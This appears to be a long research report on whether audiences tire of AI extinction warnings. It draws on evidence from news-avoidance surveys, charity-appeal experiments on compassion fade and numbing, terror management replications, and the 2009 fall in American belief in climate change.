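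Women avoid the news somewhat more than men in several countries. In Australia, 72% of women and 67% of men avoided it in 2025, according to Zee Feed (2025), though this count evidently includes people who do so only occasionally. In Portugal, Lusa reported that women and older people more often mentioned fatigue and emotional impact, while younger people more often mentioned a lack of relevance. People also avoid the news for reasons other than distress. The Science Media Centre's *Why New Zealanders avoid the news* described a survey of more than 1,200 people in which lack of trust was a key reason, alongside the effect on mood. People who distrust the news may ignore an extinction warning just because it appeared there.

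### Deliberate avoidance and lost interest

Morten Skovsgaard and Kim Andersen, media researchers in Denmark, distinguish intentional from unintentional avoidance in *Conceptualizing News Avoidance* (2020). Intentional avoiders dislike something about the news, such as its gloom, its volume or its perceived bias. Unintentional avoiders have nothing against the news, but they see very little of it because they prefer the many other things available to watch. The Reuters Institute's question identifies only intentional avoiders, since someone who misses the news by playing video games every evening isn't "actively trying" to avoid it.

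The question about deliberate avoidance can miss other reasons why people use less news. Between 2017 and 2025, deliberate avoidance rose by 12 points both among people aged 18 to 24 and among those aged 55 and over, but daily news use fell by 15 points in the younger group and only five in the older one. If deliberate avoidance were the main cause, the two declines should have been closer. The institute puts more weight on the move to social media, where young people come across news while looking for something else.

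Interest in news has also kept falling while avoidance has levelled off. Egan said that interest had dropped by about 15 points in five years, to less than half of respondents. "Casual users", who have little interest in news and seldom follow it, have grown from 16% of the audience to about a quarter. People who had grown bored with AI extinction warnings might well be in this group and not among the avoiders, but so would people who had lost interest in news for unrelated reasons.

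Deliberate avoiders also differ in how much they avoid. *Avoiding the News*, by Benjamin Toff, Ruth Palmer and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, draws on interviews in Britain, Spain and the United States and concentrates on consistent avoiders, who get almost no news. The institute's research associates consistent avoidance with low interest in news and low levels of education. Selective avoiders still follow the news but protect themselves from it at certain times or on certain topics. Making an extinction warning less distressing might keep some of them reading. Consistent avoiders would probably never see the warning in either form unless a friend shared it or it appeared in their social media feed.

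### Negative headlines still win clicks

The best experimental evidence suggests that negative headlines attract more readers than cheerful ones, the opposite of what we would expect if gloom drove people away. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed headline tests that the website Upworthy ran between January 2013 and April 2015. Upworthy wrote several headlines for each story, showed them to different visitors at random and counted the clicks. Because the story stayed the same, any consistent difference in clicks had to come from how the editors presented it.

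After removing unsuitable experiments, the researchers had 12,448 left, with 53,699 headlines that Upworthy had displayed more than 205 million times. They counted positive and negative words using a standard dictionary. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by about 1%.

These are relative changes to a small number. On average, 1.39% of the people shown a headline clicked on it, or 1,390 out of 100,000. One more negative word would add about 32 readers. Other features of a headline can matter far more. In one test, four headlines for a story about a little girl and some cartoons had click rates between 0.66% and 1.10%, and both the least and the most clicked were gloomy.

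Words associated with sadness raised the click rate slightly, while words associated with fear lowered it, although Robertson and colleagues had predicted that fear would attract readers. They suggest that fear may do more to make people share a story publicly than to make them read it privately. The difference between sadness and fear is relevant to extinction warnings, which are mostly about fear. But Upworthy's stories were largely about people, politics, parenting and entertainment, and a dictionary-based count of fear words doesn't show how people would react to a scientist predicting their deaths.

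The click figures and the avoidance figures are compatible because they describe different decisions. Upworthy measured what people chose when they were already looking at a headline, so its experiment excluded anyone who had stayed away that day. Suppose a site with 100,000 visitors gains 32 clicks by switching to the more negative headline. If a year of such headlines then led 3% of visitors to stop coming, the remaining 97,000 would produce about 1,379 clicks, fewer than the site had at the start. Every test during that year would still have favoured the negative headline. Robertson and colleagues do not show that this happened, and they could not have shown it with their data, because Upworthy's archive does not follow individual visitors.

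One of their results looks a little like fatigue. Headlines drew fewer clicks later in Upworthy's life, and on a common scale this association was about 20 times as strong as the effect of negative words. The researchers suggest that the site's style worked best while it was new to readers. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody randomly assigned headlines to early or late dates. The audience may have changed as the site grew, or other sites may have copied its style. Even if the style did wear out, negative headlines still drew more clicks than positive ones.

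### Constructive journalism as a remedy

Some publishers have tried to win avoiders back. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet has a button in its app that filters out difficult stories, and Canada's Globe and Mail has appointed a happiness reporter. The BBC and South Africa's Daily Maverick each have a section for good news. These measures may keep people from giving up on the news altogether, but a reader who uses Svenska Dagbladet's filter might never see an extinction warning and would still count as a regular user of the app.

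Journalists who practise constructive journalism, or solutions journalism, report on a problem and also investigate how people are responding to it and whether the response works. Karen McIntyre tested the idea in an experiment published as *Solutions Journalism* (2019). Readers whose story included an effective solution felt less negative, and liked the article more, than readers whose story had no solution or an ineffective one. They were no more likely to act on the problem or to say they intended to.

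That finding is encouraging for an editor who wants readers to feel better, but less so for a campaigner who wants them to write to a legislator. McIntyre's participants also read the article because a researcher gave it to them, so the experiment couldn't show whether constructive stories bring news avoiders back. AI extinction is a harder subject for such stories because no one can point to a solution that has already worked. A journalist can report on a proposed law or a safety test, but would mislead readers by presenting either as proof that the danger is under control.

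### Avoidance of climate news

Climate change is the subject closest to AI extinction on which researchers have measured news avoidance separately. The Reuters Institute's *How we follow climate change*, based on a 2022 survey in eight countries, found that avoidance of climate news was almost as widespread as avoidance of news in general. Climate news avoidance ranged from 10% in Japan to 41% in India.

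These figures use a stricter cut-off than the Digital News Report. Statista's *News audiences avoiding news about climate change in selected countries worldwide* counts only people who "always or often" avoid climate news and leaves out those who do so sometimes. Japan's 10% therefore cannot be compared directly with its 11% for general news avoidance in 2025.

The reasons people gave are more useful for judging the fatigue claim, because they included repetition. According to Statista's *Reasons for avoiding news about climate change worldwide as of September 2022*, 27% of those avoiding climate news felt there was nothing really new in it. The same share called it untrustworthy or biased, and 26% said it worsened their mood. Repetition was about as common a reason as distrust or the effect on mood, but roughly three quarters of avoiders did not choose it. Those who did might come back for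 a story that told them something new, so their answers are not necessarily a reason to publish less about the climate.

*Who Avoids Climate News?*, a study of eight countries published in the journal *Journalism*, compared people who avoid climate news with people who don't, instead of relying on the reasons avoiders gave. Younger people and people on the political right were consistently more likely to avoid it, and a poor opinion of the news was a major factor. Emotions mattered much less. Worry did not make people avoid climate news, and fear, anger and stress were mostly irrelevant outside India and Japan. This counts against the idea that people avoid climate news because the coverage is frightening. Boredom could still be a cause, since bored readers may well have a poor opinion of the coverage.

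People can also see less news on a subject because journalists produce less of it. The institute's climate survey, which Ipsos carried out among more than 8,000 people in autumn 2025, led to two quite different headlines. Creatives Unite's *Climate news engagement falling across Europe as trust gaps widen* (2025) emphasised that consumption was slipping and that only 47% of people had come across climate news in the previous week. The University of Oxford's *Climate interest stays high as news coverage fades, new RISJ report warns* (2025) emphasised the shrinking supply. A reader who saw only the first headline could easily conclude that the audience had turned away. The lull in AI extinction warnings in 2024 and 2025 could be misread in the same way.

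### From general avoidance to AI

Researchers do not appear to have published any survey that measures avoidance of AI news directly. The 2026 Digital News Report includes a related question about whether the media were covering six long-running stories well: the cost of living, the war in Ukraine, the conflict in the Middle East, climate change, immigration and Trump's second presidency. AI was not among them. The question also doesn't measure avoidance, since people who think a subject is badly covered may read more about it elsewhere.

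Without a direct measure, figures on general news avoidance can either overstate or understate fatigue with AI extinction warnings. For example, a woman might delete her news app in January because she can't bear any more reports from Gaza, and by September have missed most of what researchers have said about AI and extinction. She would count as an avoider, but she can hardly be tired of warnings she hasn't heard. A man who reads about politics and football every day but skips anything about AI would answer "never" to the institute's question, although the fatigue claim may well apply to him.

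People who avoid the news may still come across the subject. Nearly everyone in the Annenberg survey had heard something about AI. Among people under 24, 52% now get their news mainly from social media and video networks, where a post like Coxon's can appear alongside recipes and jokes.

A pollster could measure avoidance of AI news by asking the institute's question about AI, and then about another subject, such as the cost of living. The second question is necessary because people who avoid all news will also avoid AI news. Suppose 300 of 1,000 respondents say they avoid AI news, and 240 of those also avoid news about the cost of living. The other 60 are avoiding AI rather than bad news in general. If 20 of them say they have heard it all before, the most direct evidence of fatigue with AI coverage comes from 2% of the sample, although 30% avoid AI news. To connect that 2% with extinction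 warnings, the pollster would still have to ask what they had heard too often, since it might have been news about chatbots, share prices or job losses.

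## Finding out why people turn away from distressing messages

Even if a survey identified the people who skip news about AI extinction, campaigners would still need to know why they skip it, because someone who feels nothing needs a different message from someone who feels too much. Psychologists and sociologists have proposed several explanations for why people turn away from distressing messages, based largely on charity appeals and climate change, and each implies a different remedy.

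### Compassion fatigue, from nurses to news audiences

The term "compassion fatigue" began in healthcare. Carla Joinson used it in a nursing magazine in 1992 for a kind of burnout in which nurses lose their ability to care about patients. Charles Figley, a psychologist who studies trauma, applied it more widely to people who help the traumatised. *Compassion Fatigue* (Figley, 2002) describes the pain that exposure to other people's trauma sometimes directly causes in caring people. Ordinary burnout can come from long hours or bad management, without such exposure. According to *Countering Compassion Fatigue*, the concept "lacks clarity" even within nursing.

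Writers on the media then borrowed the idea, as Gabbert (2018) recounts in an essay for The Guardian. The journalist and scholar Susan Moeller argued in a 1999 book that news organisations rush from one disaster to the next until the public falls into a "compassion fatigue stupor". But unlike a nurse, a television viewer sees suffering for a few minutes, has no duty to relieve it and can switch it off.

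*Compassion Fatigue* (Kinnick, Krugman and Cameron, 1996) was the first known attempt to measure compassion fatigue in news audiences. The researchers telephoned a sample of ordinary adults and asked about AIDS, homelessness, violent crime and child abuse. They found some fatigue about all four, though the amount varied. Fatigue depended on the situation and was not a personality trait, so the same person could be weary of one problem and still care about another. Kinnick and colleagues suggest that media coverage may contribute to fatigue, but their evidence about causes is weaker because a single survey can't show that people had once cared more.

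David Campbell, who writes about photojournalism, called audience compassion fatigue a myth in an essay on the subject. According to *David Campbell addresses the myth of compassion fatigue*, the essay covers the origins of the idea, the critic Susan Sontag's reversal of her earlier thesis, and the kind of evidence that would show a real problem. Very little such evidence exists. *Compassionate Horror or Compassion Fatigue?* (2020), a focus-group study of war photographs, cites Campbell's point that few researchers have studied how audiences respond to such pictures. The lack of evidence is a good reason to doubt confident claims that the public has gone numb, though it doesn't prove that audiences never tire.

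One case is evidence against the idea that distressing news exhausts people permanently. In September 2015, more than four years into the Syrian war, newspapers published photographs of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old boy who had drowned on the way to Greece. Daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees rose 55-fold, according to *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers*. The drowning of 700 refugees the following May received much less coverage, and politicians showed little compassion. Fatigue might explain the difference, but so might the lack of a comparable photograph.

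### Numbing as the number of victims grows

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, thinks our feelings respond poorly to large numbers. In Slovic's model, a person pays attention to someone in need, forms a mental picture of them, feels something, and helps because of that feeling. Most people can picture one hungry girl but find it harder to picture eight hungry children as individuals, so they feel less for each child and may even feel less in total. Slovic calls this psychic numbing.

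Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, tested how few victims it takes for the numbing to begin. They paid 168 Swedish students 70 kronor each for completing a survey, then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. Students who read about one child gave an average of 24.5 kronor, and those who read about two gave 21.5. The difference is small and would not have been significant in a conventional two-sided test. In another experiment, 107 students gave 24.9 kronor for one child, 23.4 for two and 21.3 for eight. Sensors on their faces showed that the muscle used in smiling was most active when they saw a single child. Västfjäll and colleagues concluded that people give less to groups because they lose a pleasant feeling, not because larger groups upset them more.

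The effect disappeared when the researchers described the children as a family and showed them in one photograph. Students offered 31.8 kronor for a single child, 20.0 for eight unrelated children, and 32.1 for the same eight presented as a family. The donations were hypothetical and each group had about 26 students, so the exact amounts are uncertain.

The experiment with facial sensors also gives rare evidence about repetition, because each student saw 24 appeals in a row. Donations and feelings were both higher early in the session, which is consistent with fatigue. The students had no need to save money for later appeals, since the researchers would collect only one donation, chosen at random. But they may have grown tired of sitting in a laboratory rather than of the appeals for children.

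Larger experiments have often failed to find numbing. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, showed charity appeals to 924 Americans and then to another 1,085, and found no significant difference between appeals about one person and appeals about many. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, reports that Maier and colleagues (2024) found no support for the related claim that people give more to an identified victim than to a statistic. However, Butts and colleagues (2019), in *Helping one or helping many?*, combined 41 studies with 13,259 participants and found that people do help larger groups less. Such averages can be too high if researchers tend to publish only positive results. Numbing may well occur in some settings, but it is too unreliable to assume whenever an audience fails to respond.

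It may also matter less to campaigners who want a law than to charities that want money. In an earlier study, Hart found that people supported climate policies more after reading about many threatened polar bears than after reading about one. People can see a problem as a private misfortune when it has a single victim, but are more likely to think the government should act when it has many.

### Holding back feeling when help looks costly

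Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne think people can feel strongly for large groups but sometimes stop themselves. On their account, a person sees that many people need help, expects helping to be expensive or the distress to be overwhelming, and holds the feeling back before it can develop.

Cameron and Payne (2011), in *Escaping Affect*, showed 120 American students photographs of either one child or eight children from Darfur, a region of Sudan at war. They warned half the students that a question about donating money would follow. Students who were not warned felt more compassion for eight children than for one. Those who were warned felt slightly less for the eight, although that difference could be chance.

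In a second experiment, 60 students moved a slider to show how upset they were from moment to moment. Only those who were good at controlling their emotions felt less for larger groups. They seem to have stopped their distress from building up, because it did not rise and then fall, as it would have if they had suppressed it after feeling it. In a third experiment, Cameron and Payne told some students to damp down their emotions and others to let themselves feel. Only the students who damped down their emotions felt less for the larger group.

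Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022), in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, repeated the first experiment online with 1,177 Americans and got a different result. People felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they had been warned about a donation. But the warning hardly changed what people expected, which weakens this result as evidence against Cameron and Payne. About 67% of those warned expected to be asked for money, but so did 59% of the others, probably because the materials looked like a charity advertisement. The stronger evidence against Cameron and Payne is that people who expected a request reported more compassion than people who didn't. Slovic and Västfjäll, who prefer the numbing explanation, co-wrote the replication. The team did not repeat the other two experiments.

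### Helplessness

People can also turn away because they see no way to help. If anything they could do seems useless, paying attention only makes them feel bad, so they stop. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* (Markowitz, Slovic and colleagues, 2013) describes a "drop-in-the-bucket" effect, in which people judge help by the proportion of a problem it solves. Saving ten people then feels worthwhile if 20 are in danger, but pointless if 10,000 are.

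In experiments published in 2015, Västfjäll, Slovic and Marcus Mayorga found that people took less pleasure in helping some children when they also learned of others they could not help. They called this "pseudoinefficacy" because the help is just as valuable to the children who receive it. A volunteer who helps to pass a state AI law might feel the same way after remembering that companies elsewhere can carry on as before.

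The evidence that helplessness reduces giving is mixed. In one of the 2014 experiments, students thought a donation was slightly less likely to make a real difference to two children than to one, but this did not explain why they gave less. Cameron and Payne found that students' views of how useful their help would be did not change with the number of children or with whether they expected to be asked for help. Butts and colleagues found that perceived impact and the expectation of feeling good explained the drop in helping better than empathy did. Their result deserves more weight than either experiment alone because it draws on many studies.

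Helplessness could also make repeated warnings less effective over time. *Debunking 'compassion fatigue'*, an opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor, argued that people tire of causes that make no progress, rather than running out of compassion. The article offers no data, but the idea would be easy to test. If it is right, people who hear of a victory between warnings should stay interested longer than people who hear only warnings.

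### Denial and apathy

When a problem causes unbearable fear or guilt, people may accept that it exists and still avoid thinking about it. The sociologist Kari Norgaard found this while interviewing people about climate change in a Norwegian community. *Cognitive and Behavioral Challenges in Responding to Climate Change* (Norgaard, 2009) describes a "double life" in which residents knew the science but kept it apart from their everyday lives. One resident held their hands in front of their eyes and said that "people want to protect themselves a bit". A father called Eirik felt guilty about flying but wanted his family to have the same holidays as their friends.

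The residents also helped one another avoid the subject. Climate change was awkward to bring up in conversation, and admitting confusion about it went against a local ideal of toughness, so someone willing to face the problem might have found nobody to discuss it with. People can also play down a problem to protect their faith in their society, which psychologists call system justification.

Norgaard uses three categories from the sociologist Stanley Cohen. In literal denial, people say something isn't happening. In interpretive denial, they accept the facts but give them a more comfortable meaning, as when an army calls dead civilians "collateral damage". In implicatory denial, they accept the facts and their meaning but not the duty to act. Norgaard mostly saw implicatory denial. An AI researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and carries on working as before might be another example,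 unless they believe their work reduces the risk.

Interviews are a good way to learn how people experience a problem, but they can't prove that fear or guilt caused the inaction. To show that, Norgaard would have needed to compare these residents with equally frightened people who did act.

Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, warns in *Climate Change Risk Communication* (2009) that denial is easy to confuse with apathy. He defines apathetic people as those who have too many other concerns, and people in denial as those who can't bear to think about the issue. Both groups will say they aren't interested, but they need opposite treatment. Alarming information may wake up an apathetic person, but it drives someone in denial further away. Sandman's example is Helen Caldicott, a doctor who campaigned against nuclear weapons by describing what a bomb would do to the place where her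 audience was sitting. By Sandman's account, thousands of people became activists after these speeches, and thousands of others left more numb than they had arrived.

Giving people something useful to do should help both groups, as researchers on fear appeals also stress. For people in denial, Sandman recommends saying that fear is natural, offering a choice of actions and letting them see others cope with the same fear. False reassurance makes matters worse because it implies that their fear is wrong. Guilt needs gentler handling, since saying "it's natural that you feel guilty" can sound like an accusation.

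Sandman's distinction is useful, but his test for it is unreliable. He would show people alarming information and see whether they move towards the issue or away from it. Someone who finds the information exaggerated or dislikes the speaker will also move away. Sandman accepts that people can disagree on the merits, and admits to finding little quantitative evidence for or against the importance of denial. He nevertheless suspects that terror is why the public never took much interest in chemicals that disrupt hormones, though indifference would explain that just as well.

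Apathy is a safer first guess than denial. Sandman himself considers it much more common, and in the eight-country study of climate news, worry did not make people avoid the subject. Calling the reaction denial also implies that the person believes in the danger at some level, which is unfair to someone who has considered the case for AI extinction and found it unconvincing.

### Terror management theory

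Trippenbach and colleagues, who favour messages about more immediate AI harms, use terror management theory to argue that extinction warnings make people reject the message. Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon, who proposed the theory in 1986, reasoned that people are distressed by knowing they will die and find comfort in a culture whose values seem larger and more lasting than themselves. A reminder of death should therefore make them defend those values more strongly. Applying the theory to AI in this way means assuming that an extinction warning makes people think about death, that these thoughts make them defend their values, and that they do so by rejecting the warning.

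There is good evidence that reminders of death bring it to mind. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, ran an experiment in 22 laboratories with more than 3,400 participants. Some wrote about their own death and others about dental pain. Many then completed words such as "COFF__", which could become "coffee" or "coffin". Those who had written about death produced more death-related words, particularly if they did the word task immediately.

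The evidence that people then defend their values is much weaker. The Center for Open Science's *Many Labs 4* repeated a well-known 1994 experiment, in which Americans reminded of death had reacted more strongly to essays praising or criticising the United States, with more than 2,000 people at 21 laboratories. The reminder changed people's reactions by only 0.07 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people normally differ), with a margin of error that included zero. Advice from the original researchers, which some laboratories had, made no difference. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* describes two more studies, of 101 people in Norway and 784 in the United States, in which reminders of death did not make people more patriotic.

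Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Pyszczynski, who defend the theory, replied in 2020 that the Many Labs team had not followed its preregistered plan and so might have missed a real effect. This is a serious objection, because researchers who depart from a plan can change their results without meaning to. But *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (2020) analysed the same data in many different ways and still found evidence against the effect. The Many Labs team has acknowledged that the effect may still be real. If so, it is probably small or limited to particular conditions.

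The last assumption is doubtful even if the theory is correct. People who defend their values will reject an AI warning only if those values favour AI. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, so a reminder of death could just as well make them more cautious. An investor who sees technology as humanity's great achievement might reject the warning instead. The theory therefore gives campaigners little reason to avoid the subject of extinction, though people may still dislike thinking about death simply because it is unpleasant.

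### From charity appeals to extinction warnings

An extinction warning concerns the listener's own future, not strangers with names and faces, so these explanations don't all carry over equally well.

Numbing is hard to apply to this case. A warning about "humanity" gives people no specific person to picture, but a parent who hears it may think of their own child. Numbing also can't easily explain a decline in interest over time, because the number of people at risk is the same in every extinction warning. If the size of that number puts people off, it should have done so in 2023.

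Whether people hold back their feelings may depend on what a campaigner asks of them. Signing a petition takes almost no effort, while resigning from an AI company can mean giving up a fortune. For most listeners, the distress is likely to be harder to bear than the request, and they may avoid the subject even when nobody asks them for anything.

Helplessness is the explanation most likely to apply to AI extinction warnings too, because it doesn't depend on who the victims are. Many listeners will notice the mismatch if a speaker predicts the end of humanity and then asks them to share a post. Sandman saw the same problem when climate activists described a planetary crisis and recommended new light bulbs.

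Fear should also carry over, perhaps more strongly, since the danger is to the listener. Guilt probably matters less than it did in Norway. Eirik could connect his own flights to climate change, but most people have no direct part in building AI. AI companies' employees and investors are the likely exceptions.

Any of these mechanisms can operate the first time someone hears a warning, so finding one doesn't show fatigue from repeated warnings, which has a different remedy.

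A campaigner can narrow down why people turn away by changing one part of a message and sending each version to a random group. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 people respond to a plain warning, 22 to the same warning with one family's story, and 60 when it includes a specific request to a legislator and evidence that such requests have worked. This would suggest helplessness more than numbing, though not conclusively, because some of the 60 may just have been glad to have clear instructions.

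| Possible cause | Sign in the audience | Remedy it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Apathy | Alarming information raises interest, at least briefly | Show why the danger deserves attention |
| Numbing | People respond to one person or family but not to a total | Describe individuals or a close group |
| Holding back feeling | The response drops when people expect a costly request | Ask for something smaller and state the cost early |
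| Helplessness | People say they are worried but that nothing would help | Offer an action and evidence that it can work |
| Denial | People accept the danger, avoid the subject and withdraw further when alarmed | Acknowledge the fear, avoid blame and offer a choice of actions |
| Defending values against thoughts of death | Reminders of death make people cling to their group's values | None until better evidence exists |

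## Checking the climate precedent

Experiments on charity appeals last minutes, so they can't show what years of warnings do to a whole country. Climate change is a better test. By 2009, scientists and campaigners had been warning about it for two decades. That year, pollsters found a sharp fall in the share of Americans who believed the planet was warming. "Apocalypse fatigue" became a popular explanation for the fall.

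### The 2009 essay

Word Spy, a dictionary of new words, traces "apocalypse fatigue" to February 1992, when Pat Michaels, a climatologist sceptical of the direst forecasts, used the phrase on CNN to complain about "apocalyptic pronouncements". Michaels thought the warnings were hype, whereas Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger, who later made the phrase well known, wanted governments to cut emissions and thought the warnings made that harder.

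Their essay, "Apocalypse Fatigue: Losing the Public on Climate Change", appeared in the magazine Yale Environment 360 on 16 November 2009, and Common Dreams also published it. Three days earlier, Science's *Amid Worrisome Signs of Warming, ‘Climate Fatigue’ Sets In* (2009) had reported the same worry, that a "drumbeat of dire warnings" was eroding public concern.

Nordhaus and Shellenberger started from Pew Research Center polls in which the share of Americans who believed warming was occurring fell from 79% in July 2006 to 71% in April 2008 and 56% in October 2009 (57% in Pew's own report). They offered two psychological reasons why warnings had failed to stop the decline. The first was that people felt little threat, because climate change is distant in time and space, is hard to picture, and has no obvious enemy. The second was system justification, people's need to see the existing social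 order as fair even when it disadvantages them. Nordhaus and Shellenberger argued that campaigners threatened this need by calling business as usual immoral and demanding a different way of life, and that many Americans decided the fault lay with the science rather than with how they lived. They also argued that some advocates had exaggerated well beyond the scientific consensus, which gave people a fair reason for doubt.

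Very little of this is about fatigue. Nordhaus and Shellenberger had no data on how many warnings people had heard, and they were describing a backlash against the demands that came with those warnings.

They also wrote that public opinion on warming had been "remarkably stable" for most of two decades, through periods of heavy coverage and periods of neglect. About two thirds of Americans had consistently believed in warming and supported government action, but only 35% to 40% worried about it a great deal, and almost nobody named it unprompted as a top national problem.

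If two decades of warnings left concern where it was, that record supports Nordhaus and Shellenberger's claim that warnings are a poor way to raise concern. But it undermines their claim that warnings do damage, because each period of heavy coverage should then have lowered belief. The pair also wrote that alarmed advocates drive away "a conservative or moderate for every liberal they recruit". A one-for-one exchange would leave the total unchanged, so it can't explain a fall of 14 points in 18 months. The Breakthrough Institute's *Apocalypse Fatigue* (2009), a summary from their own think tank, claimed more modestly that the decline was "partly due" to fatigue.

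### The size and timing of the fall

Pew Research Center's *Fewer Americans See Solid Evidence of Global Warming* (2009) includes several earlier results that the essay left out.

| Pew survey | See solid evidence of warming | Call it a very serious problem |
|---|---|---|
| June 2006 | 70% | 41% |
| July 2006 | 79% | 43% |
| August 2006 | 77% | – |
| January 2007 | 77% | 45% |
| April 2008 | 71% | 44% |
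| April–May 2009 | – | 47% |
| October 2009 | 57% | 35% |

The essay's case that belief was falling before the financial crisis depends on starting from July 2006. Measured from June 2006, belief had risen by a point by April 2008. The June figure looks like an outlier, since the next three surveys all found 77% or more, so a modest early decline is still likely. Pew Research Center's *Searching For Clues in the Global Warming Puzzle* also cites Gallup, which found that the share of Americans who thought the seriousness of warming was exaggerated rose from 30% in 2006 to 41% in 2009. But that share had been 38% in 2004, and it should not have fallen between 2004 and 2006 if people were steadily tiring of warnings.

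The right-hand column is even harder to explain by slow exhaustion. In the spring of 2009, the share of people who called warming very serious was higher than in any earlier survey in the table, but five months later it was 12 points lower. Unless differences between the two questionnaires produced the gap, something that summer changed people's opinions.

Jon Krosnick, a Stanford researcher who had polled on the subject since 1993, called Pew's reported drop in belief "implausible" in the Washington Examiner's *Poll* because his own surveys had found belief steady at around 80% since 1997. But a month later, ABC News and The Washington Post used a question Krosnick had devised and got 72%, down from 80% in July 2008. Belief had fallen, but the size of the drop depended on how the question was worded. Pew asked whether there was "solid evidence" of warming, which is a stricter test than asking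 for a personal opinion.

### Recession, party politics and media coverage

The recession began at the end of 2007, before even Pew's April 2008 survey. Between January 2008 and January 2009, the share of Americans who wanted environmental protection to be a top priority fell from 56% to 41%. In the same polls, illegal immigration and health costs each fell ten points, and crime fell eight. Fear for their jobs could have made people give all these issues lower priority, but climate warnings can't have made them care less about crime. The share of Americans putting the environment ahead of economic growth also fell around the previous recession, from 70% in 2000 to 47% in 2003, according to The New Republic's *The Ungreening of America*.

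Comparing places helps to separate the effect of the economy from the effect of the warnings. *Business cycle effects on concern about climate change* found that when unemployment rose in an American state, its residents became less likely to think warming was happening. People in every state could hear much the same national warnings, so fatigue doesn't easily explain why belief fell where unemployment rose. Scruggs and Benegal (2012), in *Declining public concern about climate change*, found that concern fell as much in Europe as in the United States between April 2008 and September 2009. This counts against explanations that depend entirely on American politics, but it doesn't rule out fatigue, because Europeans had also heard plenty of warnings.

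Party politics clearly mattered in the United States. In *An End to a Means*, Moynihan, Langer and Craighill (2010) broke down the ABC polls by party and found that belief in warming had fallen by 20 points among Republicans and by one among Democrats. They noted that the new government had proposed cap and trade, a climate policy in which companies buy and sell a limited number of permits to pollute. In their view, a Republican who disliked the policy might oppose it by telling a pollster that warming wasn't happening. They therefore prefer to call the answers "expressed belief".

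This is a good explanation of why the loss was so lopsided, but Pew's data fit it less well. Belief fell most among moderate and liberal Republicans, by 28 points, though only 4% of them had heard a lot about cap and trade. It fell by 11 points among conservative Republicans, 28% of whom had heard a lot. The first group included only 107 people, and people can pick up their party's attitude without following a bill. Still, knowledge of the policy can't have been the whole cause, because belief also fell by eight points among Democrats, who had no partisan reason to abandon it.

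A 2012 study by Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins combined 74 American surveys from 2002 to 2010 to test several explanations for changes in concern about climate change. Statements and votes by politicians and the state of the economy had the largest effects. Media coverage also mattered, though it largely followed the politicians and the economy. More coverage went with more concern, but if coverage had been wearing people out, it should have gone with less. Extreme weather had no effect. Pew had already found little sign that the cool summer of 2009 had reduced belief in climate change, since belief fell about as fast in states with ordinary temperatures.

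Salil Benegal's later paper, *The impact of unemployment and economic risk perceptions*, used data from 2006 to 2014 and linked economic risk to more climate denial among both Democrats and Republicans, though party remained a strong predictor. The most likely explanation for the 2009 fall in concern is that the recession lowered concern in general and a partisan fight concentrated the loss on one side. Dire warnings may have contributed, but the fall can be explained without them.

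### Experiments on backlash

The best-known experimental support for the essay came from Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). They studied the belief that the world is just and people generally get what they deserve. Climate change will hurt children who did nothing to cause it, so someone who strongly believes the world is just might find it easier to doubt the warming than to accept the injustice.

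In the first experiment, 97 Berkeley undergraduates answered questions about their politics, their scepticism about global warming and their belief in a just world. They then read an article that opened with data from the United Nations' climate panel. Half read a version that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and half read one that ended with possible solutions, such as technology to reduce emissions. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* reports that students who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical, particularly if they believed strongly in a just world. Students with the same strong belief became less sceptical after reading about solutions.

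The second experiment manipulated the belief itself. Feinberg and Willer recruited 45 people through the classified-ads site Craigslist and asked them to unscramble sentences. One group's sentences said that justice will prevail, and the other's that it often won't. Everyone then watched two videos by the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaigning charity, one showing a train speeding towards a small girl and the other showing anxious children imitating a ticking clock. Kaplan reported in *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* that the group primed to believe in justice was 29% more sceptical than the other group and 21% less willing to reduce their carbon footprints. On the six-point scale they used, a 29% difference could mean an average of only 2.6 against 2.0, with both groups still on the side of accepting the evidence.

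Neither experiment justifies leaving the danger out of a warning. All 45 people in the second one saw the same frightening videos, so Feinberg and Willer couldn't compare a dire message with a mild one. That experiment also had no group without a priming task, so it couldn't show whether one set of sentences raised scepticism or the other lowered it. In the first experiment, the cheerful ending may have helped more than the apocalyptic one harmed. Neither experiment tested fatigue, because nobody received warnings over weeks or months.

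The samples were also very small. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (2021), Willer, Abeles and colleagues, including Feinberg, acknowledged that the original studies had too few participants to give reliable results. They proposed a set of replications with 6,860 people. They also described the original contrast differently, as one between dire messages that offered a solution and dire messages that didn't, which would mean that the lack of a solution caused the problem.

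Evidence for the wider idea of system justification is mixed. In 2010 Irina Feygina, John Jost and Rachel Goldsmith reported an experiment with 41 students in which defenders of the status quo became friendlier to environmental action when they read that it was patriotic and protected "the American way of life". Kim, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, repeated the experiment with 567 American adults. The patriotic message did not change the link between defending the system and people's intentions to act, but it weakened the link with signing petitions. Among high scorers on system justification, an estimated 49% of those who read the message signed most of the petitions, compared with 34% of those who did not. The message may have had the opposite effect on low scorers, with 47% signing most of the petitions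 after reading it and 61% without it. Further checks made both differences uncertain.

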